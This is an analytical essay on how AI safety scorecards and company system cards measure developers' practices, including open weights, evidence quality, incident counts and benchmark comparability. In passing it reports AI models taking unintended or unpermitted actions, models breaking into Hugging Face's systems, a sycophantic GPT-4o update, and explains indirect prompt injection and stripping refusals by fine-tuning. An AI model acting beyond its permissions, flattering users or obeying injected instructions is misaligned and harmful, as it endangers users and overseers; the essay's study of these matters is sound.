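4. Closed development has a risk of its own, because a few companies decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone, and open models that outsiders can examine are a check on that power.

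Mistral did not state the third step, but the argument needs it.

Mistral does publish the full weights of its Large 3 model, so its customers have the control it describes. A hospital may use that control to add careful filters, but a criminal who downloads the same file will not. The third step is therefore reasonable for customers who want a safe product but fails for people who want a dangerous one. FLI's index covers both kinds of risk, so the objection can succeed against some of its criteria and not others.

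The criterion on protecting safeguards from fine-tuning (further training that can strip out a model's refusals) counts against open weights. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) noted that Mistral, DeepSeek and Z.ai had released their best models without safeguards that resist tampering. But its privacy criterion favors open weights, because it gives credit to developers whose models customers can run on their own machines. FLI lists the concentration of power among the harms that its benchmarks do not capture. Mistral is right on that point, since no criterion gives a company credit for reducing it.

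The usual reply is that releasing the weights is itself a safety decision, which the developer cannot reverse. When OpenAI found that an update had made GPT-4o too flattering, it restored the earlier version for everyone. A developer that had published the weights could post a corrected file, but could not delete the copies people already had. Companies can also decide which models to release openly. OpenAI and Google both publish weaker models and keep their strongest ones closed. Meta's framework sets a harder test for open release, requiring safeguards to hold up against attackers who can continue training the model. On this view, a low mark for publishing dangerous weights penalizes a choice, much as a chemical company might lose marks for selling a poison without checking who buys it.

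Both sides can be right, depending on what the scorecard measures. Suppose Hazel's and Rowan's models are equally capable and 1,000 people a year try to misuse each one. Hazel's safeguards stop 950 of them. Rowan trained its model to refuse just as carefully, but 600 people remove the refusals and get help. Rowan made the same effort as Hazel, but its model helps twelve times as many attackers. A scorecard that measures effort should give both companies 80%, but one that measures expected harm should score Rowan far lower. Leaving out the practices Rowan cannot adopt would hide the reason for that difference.

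Even then, 48% would not be the right score for Rowan, because it came from counting rows rather than estimating harm. If both models were too weak to help an attacker, the difference in harm would be close to zero whether or not the weights were public. How much harm public weights add depends on what the model can do, so a fixed penalty will be too harsh for weak models and too mild for the strongest.

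Openness explains only part of Mistral's F. FLI found no published safety framework, no tests for dangerous capabilities, no outside testing and no public bug bounty, and Mistral did not return the survey. A company that publishes its weights can still do all of these things. Mistral also did badly on tests that other open models passed. Its model scored 0.40 on AIR-Bench, which measures how often models refuse requests that break laws or company policies. Z.ai also publishes the weights of its best models, and its GLM 5.1 scored 0.94, the highest of the eight models with results. Customers can add their own controls to either model, so this option cannot explain the gap.

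It is difficult to test whether FLI's reviewers marked companies down for releasing open weights. The three companies that publish the weights of their best models average 0.56 on FLI's scale, against 1.63 for the other six. But all three are also based outside the United States, none has a safety framework, and only Z.ai answered the survey. Nine companies are too few to separate these explanations statistically.

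### When a criterion does not apply

Rowan lost points for safeguards it could not adopt. Real scorecards make this problem harder to see, because a missing score can mean several things. In the Future of Life Institute's grading sheets, several governance rows are marked "not applicable" for the four companies without a safety framework. Those companies could write a framework and have chosen not to, so a low mark is fair. On the benchmark pages, Meta's Muse Spark is marked "not available", which means only that the data is missing, not that the model is safe or unsafe. Anthropic's cyber entry is "not applicable" because its scaling policy sets no threshold for that risk. That might be a gap in the policy, or it might not matter, since Anthropic's other framework does set a threshold.

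A rater who scored every blank as zero would treat all of these alike. FLI does not score individual criteria, so each reviewer had to decide how to weigh a blank, and they sometimes disagreed. On whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some reviewers found "not much to evaluate", while others pointed out that nobody had reported any retaliation.

Leaving out every row that a company calls inapplicable would create a different problem. A company could raise its percentage by arguing that the rows it fails do not apply to it. This is less of a problem for the FMTI, because a company can meet a disclosure criterion by explaining that it does not use the practice. Wan and colleagues report that in the 2024 edition, several companies disclosed for the first time that they used no human labour to create training data, which contributed to that year's higher scores. The same approach would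 not work for a rating of practice, because a company that says it does not monitor users discloses its practice clearly, but the practice may still be bad.

A company whose small model only summarises invoices for businesses has little reason to spend months testing whether it could help someone make biological weapons. If a scorecard gives the company a zero for skipping those tests, it will look as negligent as a company that skipped them on one of the world's most capable models. Scorecards do compare companies this different. For example, the FMTI ranks IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, beside OpenAI and Anthropic. This is less misleading in an index of openness, where the three highest scorers all focus on business customers, than it would be in a rating of dangerous-capability tests.

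FLI concentrates on the most capable models, but it also wants at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia. It kept DeepSeek in the latest edition even though the company had no model in the top ten when FLI made its selection. DeepSeek's missing tests are still a concern, since a model just outside the top ten may be quite capable. A developer should not get an exemption simply by calling its model small. Meta's framework takes a sensible approach, in which the company compares each new model with a "reference class" of similar ones to decide which tests it needs. A small developer could do the same with few resources, and a rater could then check whether the comparison was reasonable.

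### Companies under different laws

Chinese companies publish fewer voluntary safety commitments than American ones, partly because the government sets many of the rules. The Future of Life Institute admits that this makes a fair comparison "challenging". It does not know whether companies are more likely to keep their own promises, which are common in the United States, or to follow draft laws and standards that are not yet in force, which are common in China. For each domain, it therefore gives reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese laws, local rules, standards and drafts, and lets them decide how much weight to give these. The institute explains, for example, that a voluntary standard can be hard to ignore because regulators use it to judge whether a company has obeyed a binding law.

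The summaries probably help reviewers who know little about China, but they do not make the evidence equivalent. For watermarking, FLI looked for systems that American companies had built. It found none for text at Anthropic, and noted that OpenAI had developed one without releasing it. FLI gave DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba a single shared "yes" because a Chinese standard requires labels on AI-generated content. It mentions that the standard is actively enforced, but the entry does not show how well each company's labels work. Chinese law did not help the three companies in risk assessment. FLI found no binding national rules on the most extreme risks from advanced AI, and all three got an F.

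FLI also tells each of the three that its rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership". That is a criticism only if the index is meant to reward initiative. Someone worried about fake videos has no reason to care whether a company labels them voluntarily or to avoid a fine. Mistral and its critics are divided over the same choice between grading effort and grading harm. Regulation cannot fully explain these grades, because DeepSeek scored 0.47 and Z.ai scored 0.88 under the same national laws.

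### The same scorecard in different years

Measurement invariance also matters over time, when the comparison is between editions of a scorecard rather than between groups. A company that is exactly as open in 2025 as it was in 2024 should get the same score in both years. The FMTI's average fell from 58 to 40.69 between those editions, and Wan and colleagues concluded that earlier progress on transparency had "deteriorated". Some of it had, since AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed in 2024 how much computing power and energy it used to train its model and how much carbon this emitted, but did not in 2025. The size of the overall decline depends on how much of the fall came from changes to the index itself.

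The 2023 and 2024 editions used the same 100 criteria. For 2025 the team rebuilt the list but kept the total at 100. It merged the old groups on risks, limitations and trustworthiness into one, split a question about data sources in two, and added questions about the cost of training and how the company organises its staff. Another new criterion is whether a developer measures and discloses how far its training data overlaps with the questions used to test the model. No company disclosed this adequately, so every company lost a point, even if it disclosed as much as before.

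The set of companies scored also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI joined in 2025, and all three scored below the average. The other ten companies averaged about 45, going by the group averages that Wan and colleagues report, so the newcomers account for roughly five of the 17 points by which the average fell. Some companies had dropped out, including Aleph Alpha, a German developer that had since changed its business.

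How the team gathered evidence may also have affected the scores. All 14 companies submitted their own transparency reports in 2024, but Mistral and Anthropic were among the six that did not in 2025. Companies that write their own reports score considerably higher, so the missing report may explain some of Mistral's 37-point fall. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because Anthropic also submitted no report and lost only five points. Comparing the same companies on only the criteria that both editions share would give a cleaner estimate of the trend.

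FLI's index is steadier, with 35 of its 37 criteria carried over from the previous edition, but both new criteria, on incidents and military use, are in the current-harms domain. The incidents section lists several lawsuits and criminal cases involving ChatGPT. OpenAI lost its C+ because its overall score fell by 0.03. A fall of 0.18 in the current-harms domain alone, which is less than the gap between a C+ and a C, would be enough to cause that drop. The new incidents criterion could therefore have lowered OpenAI's grade even if the company's practices had not changed.

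## What a published policy does and does not show

Most of the evidence behind a scorecard is text that companies wrote about themselves. A company can publish a policy and ignore it, or follow a good one that no outsider has read. Mistral, for example, states that it has a formal whistleblower policy and an anonymous channel for raising concerns. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) found no public copy of the policy and scored its quality at 0.5 out of 10. The policy may deserve that score, but the score may also reflect only the lack of a public copy.

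### Four levels of evidence

The evidence for a safety practice can reach four levels. At the lowest, the company has said that it does something. At the second, it has adopted the practice, with rules in force and someone responsible for them. At the third, there are records that people have carried it out, and at the fourth, there is evidence that it works. For whistleblower protection, for example, FLI looked separately at how public each company's policy is, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up.

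| Evidence level | What it would take | What FLI found by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | The company describes its protections | Anthropic and OpenAI publish full policies; Google DeepMind and Meta gave details in FLI's survey |
| Adopted | Reporting channels exist, and staff know about them | OpenAI and Meta have reporting lines run by outside firms; Meta is still writing its procedure for AI risks |
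| Carried out | Records of reports received and investigated | No company earned any credit for tracking reports and their outcomes |
| Shown to work | Staff raise concerns safely, and the company acts on them | No company has outside certification of its system |

FLI judged quality by scoring each policy from 0 to 10 on 29 points, most of them taken from international standards. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7, and no other company scored above 1.0. Google has no public policy, so its score relies on its own survey answers.

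The companies' track records differ more than those four scores do. Meta got full marks for listing the kinds of retaliation it forbids, but it is also enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former director who wrote a memoir. An emergency arbitration ruling bars her from promoting the book, and she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. The dispute is not about a report of AI risk, so it is only indirect evidence of how Meta would treat one. Still, a careful reader might have anticipated the dispute from the 29 individual scores, though not from the average of 4.7. Meta got zero on whether its policy stops such agreements from silencing people with safety concerns, while Anthropic and Google each got 9.

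FLI's reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies. They gave Google a C- for governance and Anthropic a B, even though Google's policy had scored almost as well as Anthropic's. (The governance grade also covers company structure.) But much of the evidence on track records consists of allegations, so a rater who simply counted complaints would include disputed and rejected ones. One engineer says Google dismissed him for protesting against its military work, which Google denies. In another case on FLI's list, a judge threw out all of a Google employee's claims, including one of retaliation for whistleblowing.

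Employees could reveal more about the second and third levels than any policy can. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders who want to report risks, has interviewed current and former staff of leading AI companies. According to *Call on AI Companies*, many of them did not know, understand or trust their employer's reporting system, and one felt uncomfortable even asking about it. The interviewees are anonymous, so their answers cannot help rank the companies. The initiative also rates companies, but it warns that it rates only how open they are about their policies, and that a published policy may still be ineffective.

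### What the raters concede

Stelling and colleagues, who produced SaferAI's rating, acknowledge this problem in a section of their paper titled "We Assess Presence of Commitments, Not Quality". A company can earn marks for setting capability thresholds that are too high to catch a dangerous model, or for promising an audit even if the auditors it then hires lack the skill or independence to do it. The researchers also accept that a company with strong practices but thin documents might score below one with weaker practices and clearer documents.

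Their scoring scale is worded as if it measured implementation. At 75%, "implementation appears thorough", at 90% it appears "complete, robust, and mature", and at 100% it is "exemplary". But the researchers read only the frameworks, so they couldn't see implementation. A score of 90% means that a company has described a practice very well. Readers who see only the scale could easily think the company carries out the practice very well, which is two evidence levels higher.

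FLI gathers more kinds of evidence but has a similar difficulty. It says its risk-assessment domain covers "implemented assessments, not stated commitments", and system cards do report tests that companies say they have run. However, FLI concedes that it cannot verify individual claims and "must assume official reports are truthful", which it calls a significant limitation. Until someone else confirms the tests, a system card is only the company's statement that it ran them. How much the tests would prove is a separate question. FLI also warns, based on what it saw at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

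The lack of evidence also affects which criteria a rater chooses. FLI considers investment in protecting model weights a critical practice, but it has no criterion for this because companies rarely disclose how much they invest. A company could therefore double or halve its security spending without directly affecting its grade.

### A document as evidence

None of this makes a published policy worthless. It is a piece of evidence, and its strength depends on how much more often companies with the practice publish a policy than companies without it. Bayes' rule gives the exact relation:

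P(practice | published) = P(published | practice) × P(practice) ÷ P(published)

Suppose that 90% of companies with a particular safety practice publish a policy about it, and that 60% of companies without the practice publish one too. These figures are invented, and nobody appears to have measured the real ones. Suppose also that a rater starts out 50% sure that a company has the practice, as if picking at random from 100 companies, 50 of which have it.

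| | Publish a policy | Stay silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the practice | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Lack the practice | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

Of the 75 companies that publish a policy, 45 have the practice, so finding a policy raises the rater's estimate of the probability that a company has it from 50% to 60%. Of the 25 that don't publish one, only five have the practice, so finding no policy lowers the estimate to 20%. On these figures, a missing policy is much stronger evidence than a published one. This gives some support to raters who penalize missing policies heavily, but much less to those who give a lot of credit for published ones.

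The same arithmetic helps explain why FLI's reviewers disagreed about DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, for which they had almost no evidence on whistleblowing. Two reviewers could both interpret a missing policy correctly and still disagree. One who was 80% sure beforehand that the company protected its whistleblowers would drop to 50%, and one who was 20% sure would drop to about 6%.

Reviewers may also disagree about what to infer from a missing policy in a particular country. Suppose that 20% of companies there with a safety practice publish a policy on it, and so do 10% of companies without the practice. A reviewer who was 50% confident that a company had the practice should drop only to 47% after finding no policy. A reviewer who treats a missing policy the same way for Chinese and American companies is assuming that both groups have the same publishing habits.

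Some documents are much harder than others to produce without the practice behind them. Suppose 50 of 100 companies have a working whistleblower system. Twenty of those 50 publish yearly figures on the reports they received and what they did about them, while only two of the other 50 publish anything similar. Finding such figures for a company would raise the probability that it has a working system from 50% to 91%. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *AI Companies* treats publishing a policy as the essential first level of openness and reporting outcomes as the second. A scorecard that gives most of its credit for publishing a policy therefore gives more weight to the weaker evidence.

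### When everyone has to publish

California's SB 53 requires AI developers with annual revenue of $500 million or more (Fortune, 2026) to publish a safety framework. If a similar law made all 100 companies in the example above publish, 50 of the 100 policies would come from companies with the practice. Finding a published policy would then leave the rater's belief at 50%, where it started. A criterion such as "has a published framework" would give every company the same mark.

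While publication was voluntary, the criterion did at least separate companies that had kept a promise to publish from those that had not. Twenty developers promised to publish frameworks under the commitments made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of them, including all three Chinese signatories, had not yet done so.

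Of the nine companies in FLI's index, the five with frameworks are now the five American ones. Readers can therefore no longer tell which American company is more careful by checking whether it has a framework. The difference between these five and the other four partly reflects where each company is based.

Published frameworks can still differ in content. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) states that it complies with the California law, but FLI's reviewers gave the company a D for its framework, against Anthropic's B-, partly because xAI's doesn't connect a breached threshold to a decision about releasing the model. A law can also improve practice while making the documents less useful for comparison. If California's requirement that companies follow their own frameworks makes them all more careful, the public would be safer even though a rater would see no change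 in which companies have published.

### Whether companies keep their promises

A more direct approach is to look for signs that a company did what it promised. The largest attempt covers eight voluntary commitments that 16 companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024, on matters such as outside testing, the security of model weights and sharing information about risks. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides these into 30 yes-or-no criteria, using the White House's wording, which gives 480 scores across the 16 companies. Two researchers scored every item separately. They agreed on 76% of the items and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

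A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the criterion. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, the last to sign, got 13%, and the average was a little over half. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17% and 22.9%, but only the lower one can be right. Five companies scored above zero and none scored above 66.7%, so the average cannot exceed 21%.

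A zero in this study means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence, not that they found a broken promise. Only one of the eight commitments was about reporting to the public. A careful company also has good reason to say little about security, as the researchers acknowledge. They reply that each of their security criteria was met by at least one company, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

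Points need to be read as carefully as zeros. Companies scored highest on marking AI-generated audio and images, averaging 92%, but half of them made no models that generate audio or images and got their points automatically. The researchers also gave credit for a helpful step even when a company's other conduct worked against it. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

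Wang and colleagues therefore scored companies on whether they had published evidence of keeping their promises. That goes further than SaferAI's rating, because a company had to point to something it had done. But the evidence was the company's own account, and the study could not show whether the promises had changed anything. A company that was already testing its models in 2022 would earn the same points as one that started because of the White House.

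xAI provides a more detailed case. At the Seoul summit, the company committed itself to being open about its models' capabilities and its risk assessments. It published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and then missed its own deadline of 10 May for the final version, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported. In July it released Grok 4, its most advanced model at the time, without a system card.

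Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, told critics that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. If he was right, a rater could have correctly concluded from the missing card that xAI had not been open about its testing, but not that it had done none. Samuel Marks, a researcher at xAI's rival Anthropic, pointed out that outsiders could not tell which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, or whether the results called for more safeguards.

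xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, more than a month after the release. The final framework also came out in August, and Stelling and colleagues noticed that it left out the specific capability thresholds in the February draft. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. Anyone who compared Grok 4 only with the final framework would have missed this.

SaferAI's rating leaves out most of this history because it covers only the text of the final framework. xAI scored 22% on identifying risks, the same as Google DeepMind, and 16% overall. The overall score was low, but it would have been the same if xAI had published the Grok 4 card on time.

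xAI's record since then is mixed. It broke its new policy almost at once with a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, as Drew reported in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*. It then published the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), which describes filters against requests about biological and chemical weapons. In July 2026 the company, by then trading as SpaceXAI, launched Grok 4.5. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*, the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks AI companies' safety promises, argued that SpaceXAI had failed to publish the reports that California law requires with a new model. SpaceXAI has since issued a card whose stated "primary purpose" is to detail what the model can do. A scorecard with a yes-or-no criterion for system cards would now give the company a "yes" for Grok 4, Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.5, even though two of the three cards came late.

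Sometimes people disagree about whether a company has kept a promise because the promise is unclear. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated High for cyberattack capability. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that level, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI told Fortune that this interpretation was wrong, but it also called its own wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the model's safety report. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes the more general problem that AI companies define what safety means, judge whether they have met their own standard, and interpret the results.

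A similar argument followed in July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. The general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group, told Fortune that the model responsible appeared to meet OpenAI's definition of Critical, the higher of its two danger levels. He asked whether OpenAI disputed that.

The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* concludes that companies seem to set promises aside when they conflict with shipping a model. Its cases support the view that this happens repeatedly, but they do not show how often, because a group that looks for violations will not collect cases where a company quietly delayed a release to finish its tests.

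### Counting incidents

If documents are weak evidence of what companies do, a rater might look at safety incidents instead. FLI's new criterion on these incidents covers publicly reported cases of serious actual or potential harm and how the company responded. Some of these cases become public whatever the company does. For example, bereaved families have sued OpenAI and Google, and a jury found against Meta for $375 million over children's safety.

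Other incidents become public only if the company looks for them and then admits to them. For these, the number that a rater can count is

published incidents = actual incidents × share detected × share disclosed

Suppose two hypothetical companies, Cedar and Linden, track their incidents for a year. Cedar has ten incidents, detects eight and discloses all eight. Linden has 40, detects four and discloses two. Cedar's published record looks worse because it lists four times as many incidents as Linden's, although Cedar had only a quarter as many. Cedar could also make its published record look better by closing the team that searches for problems.

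In 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that their models had taken unintended actions during tests. A rater should count those actions as evidence of risk. But if the rater counts nothing else, the three companies will look worse than any competitor that has never searched its own test records. The Hugging Face attack was easier to count because the victim detected and reported it.

FLI partly avoids the problem by also judging how companies respond to incidents. Its reviewers credited Alibaba with having "properly addressed" a case in which its AI agent acted without permission. A rater could also separate incidents the company reported itself from those revealed by victims, courts or journalists. A long list of self-reported incidents may be a good sign if they were fixed quickly, while a long list revealed by others is harder to excuse. Even so, a company with hundreds of millions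 of users will get more complaints than one with a few thousand business customers.

Whistleblower complaints raise the same problem. If nobody at a company has reported retaliation, employees may be content, they may be afraid to speak, or no journalist may have asked them.

### Why commitments are still worth scoring

Stelling and colleagues argue that commitments are worth scoring because a public promise is useful in itself. Employees, regulators and journalists can hold the company to it, and competitors can see that such a promise is feasible. Companies may object that detailed promises expose them to legal liability, but the researchers reply that frameworks are supposed to create this kind of accountability. They therefore think it is fair to mark down a company that manages risk well in private but writes little about it.

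The cases above support part of this defence. Critics could accuse OpenAI of breaking its framework only because OpenAI had published one. People could see that xAI had removed thresholds because those thresholds had been in a public draft. Nobody can make a similar complaint about Mistral, because it has no framework.

The defence is weaker where the promises are vague. SaferAI itself says that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" at the points that matter most, including the decision to pause development. Its researchers conclude that current frameworks may be better for helping companies improve their own risk management than for helping outsiders hold them to account. They are right to give vague wording lower marks, but even 25% for a weak promise adds to the total.

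A rater who rewards only promises encourages companies to promise a lot and do little, while one who looks only for broken promises encourages them to promise nothing, since a company without a policy can't violate it. Scoring promises and follow-through in separate columns would address both problems. Mistral would get a zero for its missing framework and a blank for follow-through, while xAI would get some credit for its framework and lose marks for the late Grok 4 model card.

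## Comparing safety test results from different companies

The same percentage on the same test often means different things at different companies, although test results look easier to compare than policies. Companies run most of the tests themselves, under conditions they choose, and changing those conditions can affect a score more than changing the model.

In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its o3 model had scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well models solve problems in laboratory procedures. An older model, o1, also scored 59%, so o3 seemed no better at virology. But OpenAI had asked both models to pick one correct answer from a list. When SecureBio, which developed the test, later asked them to pick every correct answer, which is much harder, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed,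 McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) suggests that the easier version could no longer show the difference.

### Conditions that change a score

Test scores depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability, as well as on the answer format. A tester who wants to know what a determined user could do with a model has to give it suitable tools and fix trivial failures, such as answers in the wrong format. Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran AI Lab Watch, collected cases of weak elicitation in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 when Anthropic tested it and 0.51 when METR did. Anthropic's next model, Sonnet 3.7, scored 0.24 in Anthropic's own test. The gap between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was therefore ten times the gap between the two models' scores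 in Anthropic's tests, though Anthropic warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. On one of Meta's cyberattack tests, other researchers raised the score from 5% to 100%.

The number of attempts matters just as much. If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

A model that succeeds one time in ten will succeed at least once in ten tries about 65% of the time. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, but later gave its models a single attempt at AI research tasks. Google DeepMind first scored its only test of AI research ability on a single attempt, and the result was about 0.15. It then recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

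Attackers get several attempts too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts at indirect prompt injection, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. In these attacks, someone hides malicious instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 19% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra, compared with 98% for its predecessor. A company that reports resistance per attempt will look much safer than one that reports resistance to repeated attempts, even if their models are identical.

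A company may test either the bare model or the product, which adds filters, monitoring and standing instructions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows that this choice can change the result. The bare model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did, but the model did better on claude.ai, where Anthropic adds safety instructions. The claude.ai result is more relevant to a parent choosing a chatbot, while the bare-model result is more relevant to someone worried about theft, because thieves would not have to keep Anthropic's instructions.

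The same model name can refer to several versions. Anthropic saves several versions of a model during training, including a "helpful-only" one with no safeguards. OpenAI warns that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched.

### A pair of scores from September 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI published those two system cards two days apart, and both companies had results on ExploitGym, a test of offensive hacking. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an online analysis of the OpenAI model, gives the scores as 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 30.4% for Claude Fable 5.1. A rater might conclude that Astra is considerably better at hacking, and so more dangerous if misused.

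The second score, 30.4%, may be labeled with the wrong model. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share the same weights, but Fable has extra safeguards that block risky cyber tasks, and Anthropic's summary attributes its ExploitGym result to Mythos. A Mythos score measures what the model can do, while a score for Fable as the public uses it would also reflect how often the safeguards stepped in. Safeguards matter for Astra's results too, since OpenAI measured its highest cyber scores without production safeguards, according to noze. An ordinary customer of either company would probably get less hacking help than these scores suggest.

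Even if both scores come from models without safeguards, the 12-point gap could depend on the number of attempts. On a different hacking test, SRE-Bench, OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 55.9% of the tasks on the first attempt and 68.7% within four, a gain of almost 13 points. Tools, time limits and computing budgets could matter as much. A rater would need to match all of these before listing the two scores side by side.

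Who ran each test also matters. Anthropic says it generally takes other developers' figures from their own reports or from public leaderboards, though it sometimes runs the tests itself, so neighbouring numbers in a table may come from different laboratories. OpenAI cautions against comparing its latest results even with those in its own earlier cards, because its policies, graders and data change. It also corrected Astra's scores on a health test less than three weeks after publication because it had set up the test wrongly.

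Comparing Astra's 42.4% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 30.3% is more reliable, provided that OpenAI tested both under the same conditions. It supports the claim that OpenAI's new model is better at hacking than its old one. But neither comparison shows which company is safer, because ability is only one part of expected harm.

### What the reports leave out

Readers could allow for differences in test conditions if companies described them fully. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for such descriptions. It covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and its 28 criteria fall into six categories:

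- how the test relates to a real threat
- how the testers built and marked it
- how they elicited the model's abilities
- how well the model did, and with what uncertainty
- how well people, or another point of comparison, did
- what the company concluded from the results.

Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic graders, so at most 23 apply to any one test. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who also helped write the standard, applied it to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed available. For most tests, two of the reviewers scored the report separately, and then all three settled any disagreements. They then asked the companies for objections.

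Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were partly met at best, and seven were not met even in part by any report. The amount of detail varied between tests as well as companies. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one of its o3 tests, but only 8 of 22 for another. For their best-documented tests, Anthropic at least partly met 11 of 23 criteria and Google DeepMind 5 of 19.

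Several of the gaps make comparison difficult. None of the reports included an example question from its tests, a full account of elicitation, or the results that would have changed the company's conclusion. All three companies used some version of the virology test, but Google DeepMind was the only one to give labelled confidence intervals for it and the only one to leave out human scores. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google DeepMind's results, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than the experts on three tests and about the same on three more. The researchers point out that even this comparison was uneven, because the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test.

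Companies have some good reasons for leaving things out. A sample question might help an attacker, and details of elicitation might help a competitor. STREAM suggests blacking out the sensitive parts of a question, or showing the full details to an outside expert who can confirm publicly that the company followed good practice. It gives credit for such confirmation, which seems fair to companies with real secrets to protect.

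### Why the results are supposed to show safety

A company could describe a test fully without explaining why the result is reassuring. This was Stein-Perlman's main complaint about the same generation of models. OpenAI said that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats, but had not reached that threshold. Yet o3 matched or beat human experts on three of the four biology tests OpenAI reported, and OpenAI thought the fourth was becoming too easy to be informative. It did not say what score would have meant that o3 had crossed the threshold. Google DeepMind gave the results of six multiple-choice tests without any human scores. Anthropic repeatedly observed that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, which it thought might be dangerous, but a less capable model could still be dangerous.

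Stein-Perlman did not show that any of these models was unsafe. Meta's model, for example, turned out not to have dangerous hacking abilities, even though Meta's tests had been too weak to rule them out. He admits he picked his examples of bad elicitation selectively, because the companies published too little for a systematic study. His criticism of the companies' reasoning is stronger, since anyone can check whether a report links its scores to its conclusion.

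The 2026 reports are better in some of these respects. Anthropic states in each section which configuration of the model it tested. OpenAI gives 95% confidence intervals for its results on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, and says that half the prompts came from an attacking program it had not used in training. Both companies are also more open about tests that prove little. In 2025 Stein-Perlman caught Anthropic relying on a biology test that it had earlier said could not rule out danger because it was too easy. In September 2026, when a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in a worrying range on a test of its ability to run influence campaigns, Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy and used simulated people.

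Companies' conclusions have changed too. Anthropic now accepts that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, and OpenAI accepts that Astra has reached the company's Critical level for cyberattacks. A company needs less proof to admit that a model has a dangerous capability than to deny it, but the admission makes evidence for the safeguards more important. Anthropic still denies that Mythos 5.1 can replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon, though it says it is somewhat uncertain.

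Developers have made less progress on using the same tests. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* includes a table of results for seven leading models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, on nine public benchmarks for safety and related concerns. Most of the entries are blank. Only Opus 4.5 had results for more than two of the nine, whereas nearly all the developers reported results on the usual tests of knowledge and coding. Readers can now learn more about a single model from its system card, but not much more about how it compares with competitors' models.

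### Shared benchmarks

An outside group can remove many of the differences described above by giving every company's models the same questions and scoring the answers the same way. HELM Safety, a Stanford project whose results FLI uses, does this with five benchmarks, which cover social bias, self-harm and abuse, harassment and misinformation, hostile conversations, and the balance between being helpful and being harmless.

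Some differences remain, since HELM Safety lists a preview version of Gemini 3 Pro and a compressed copy of Llama 4 Maverick. The scores are also too close together to rank the leaders. Stanford HAI reports that most models from 2024 and 2025 scored between 0.90 and 0.98, and doubts that the benchmarks can still distinguish models meaningfully. HELM Safety can identify a model that is well behind, such as xAI's Grok 4 at 0.84, but a rater should give little weight to a gap between 0.97 and 0.98.

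In a 2024 paper called *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues compared language models' safety scores with their general capability, which they calculated from ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. On many safety benchmarks, the two were highly correlated. A company could therefore raise its safety score by building a more capable model, and present this as progress on safety.

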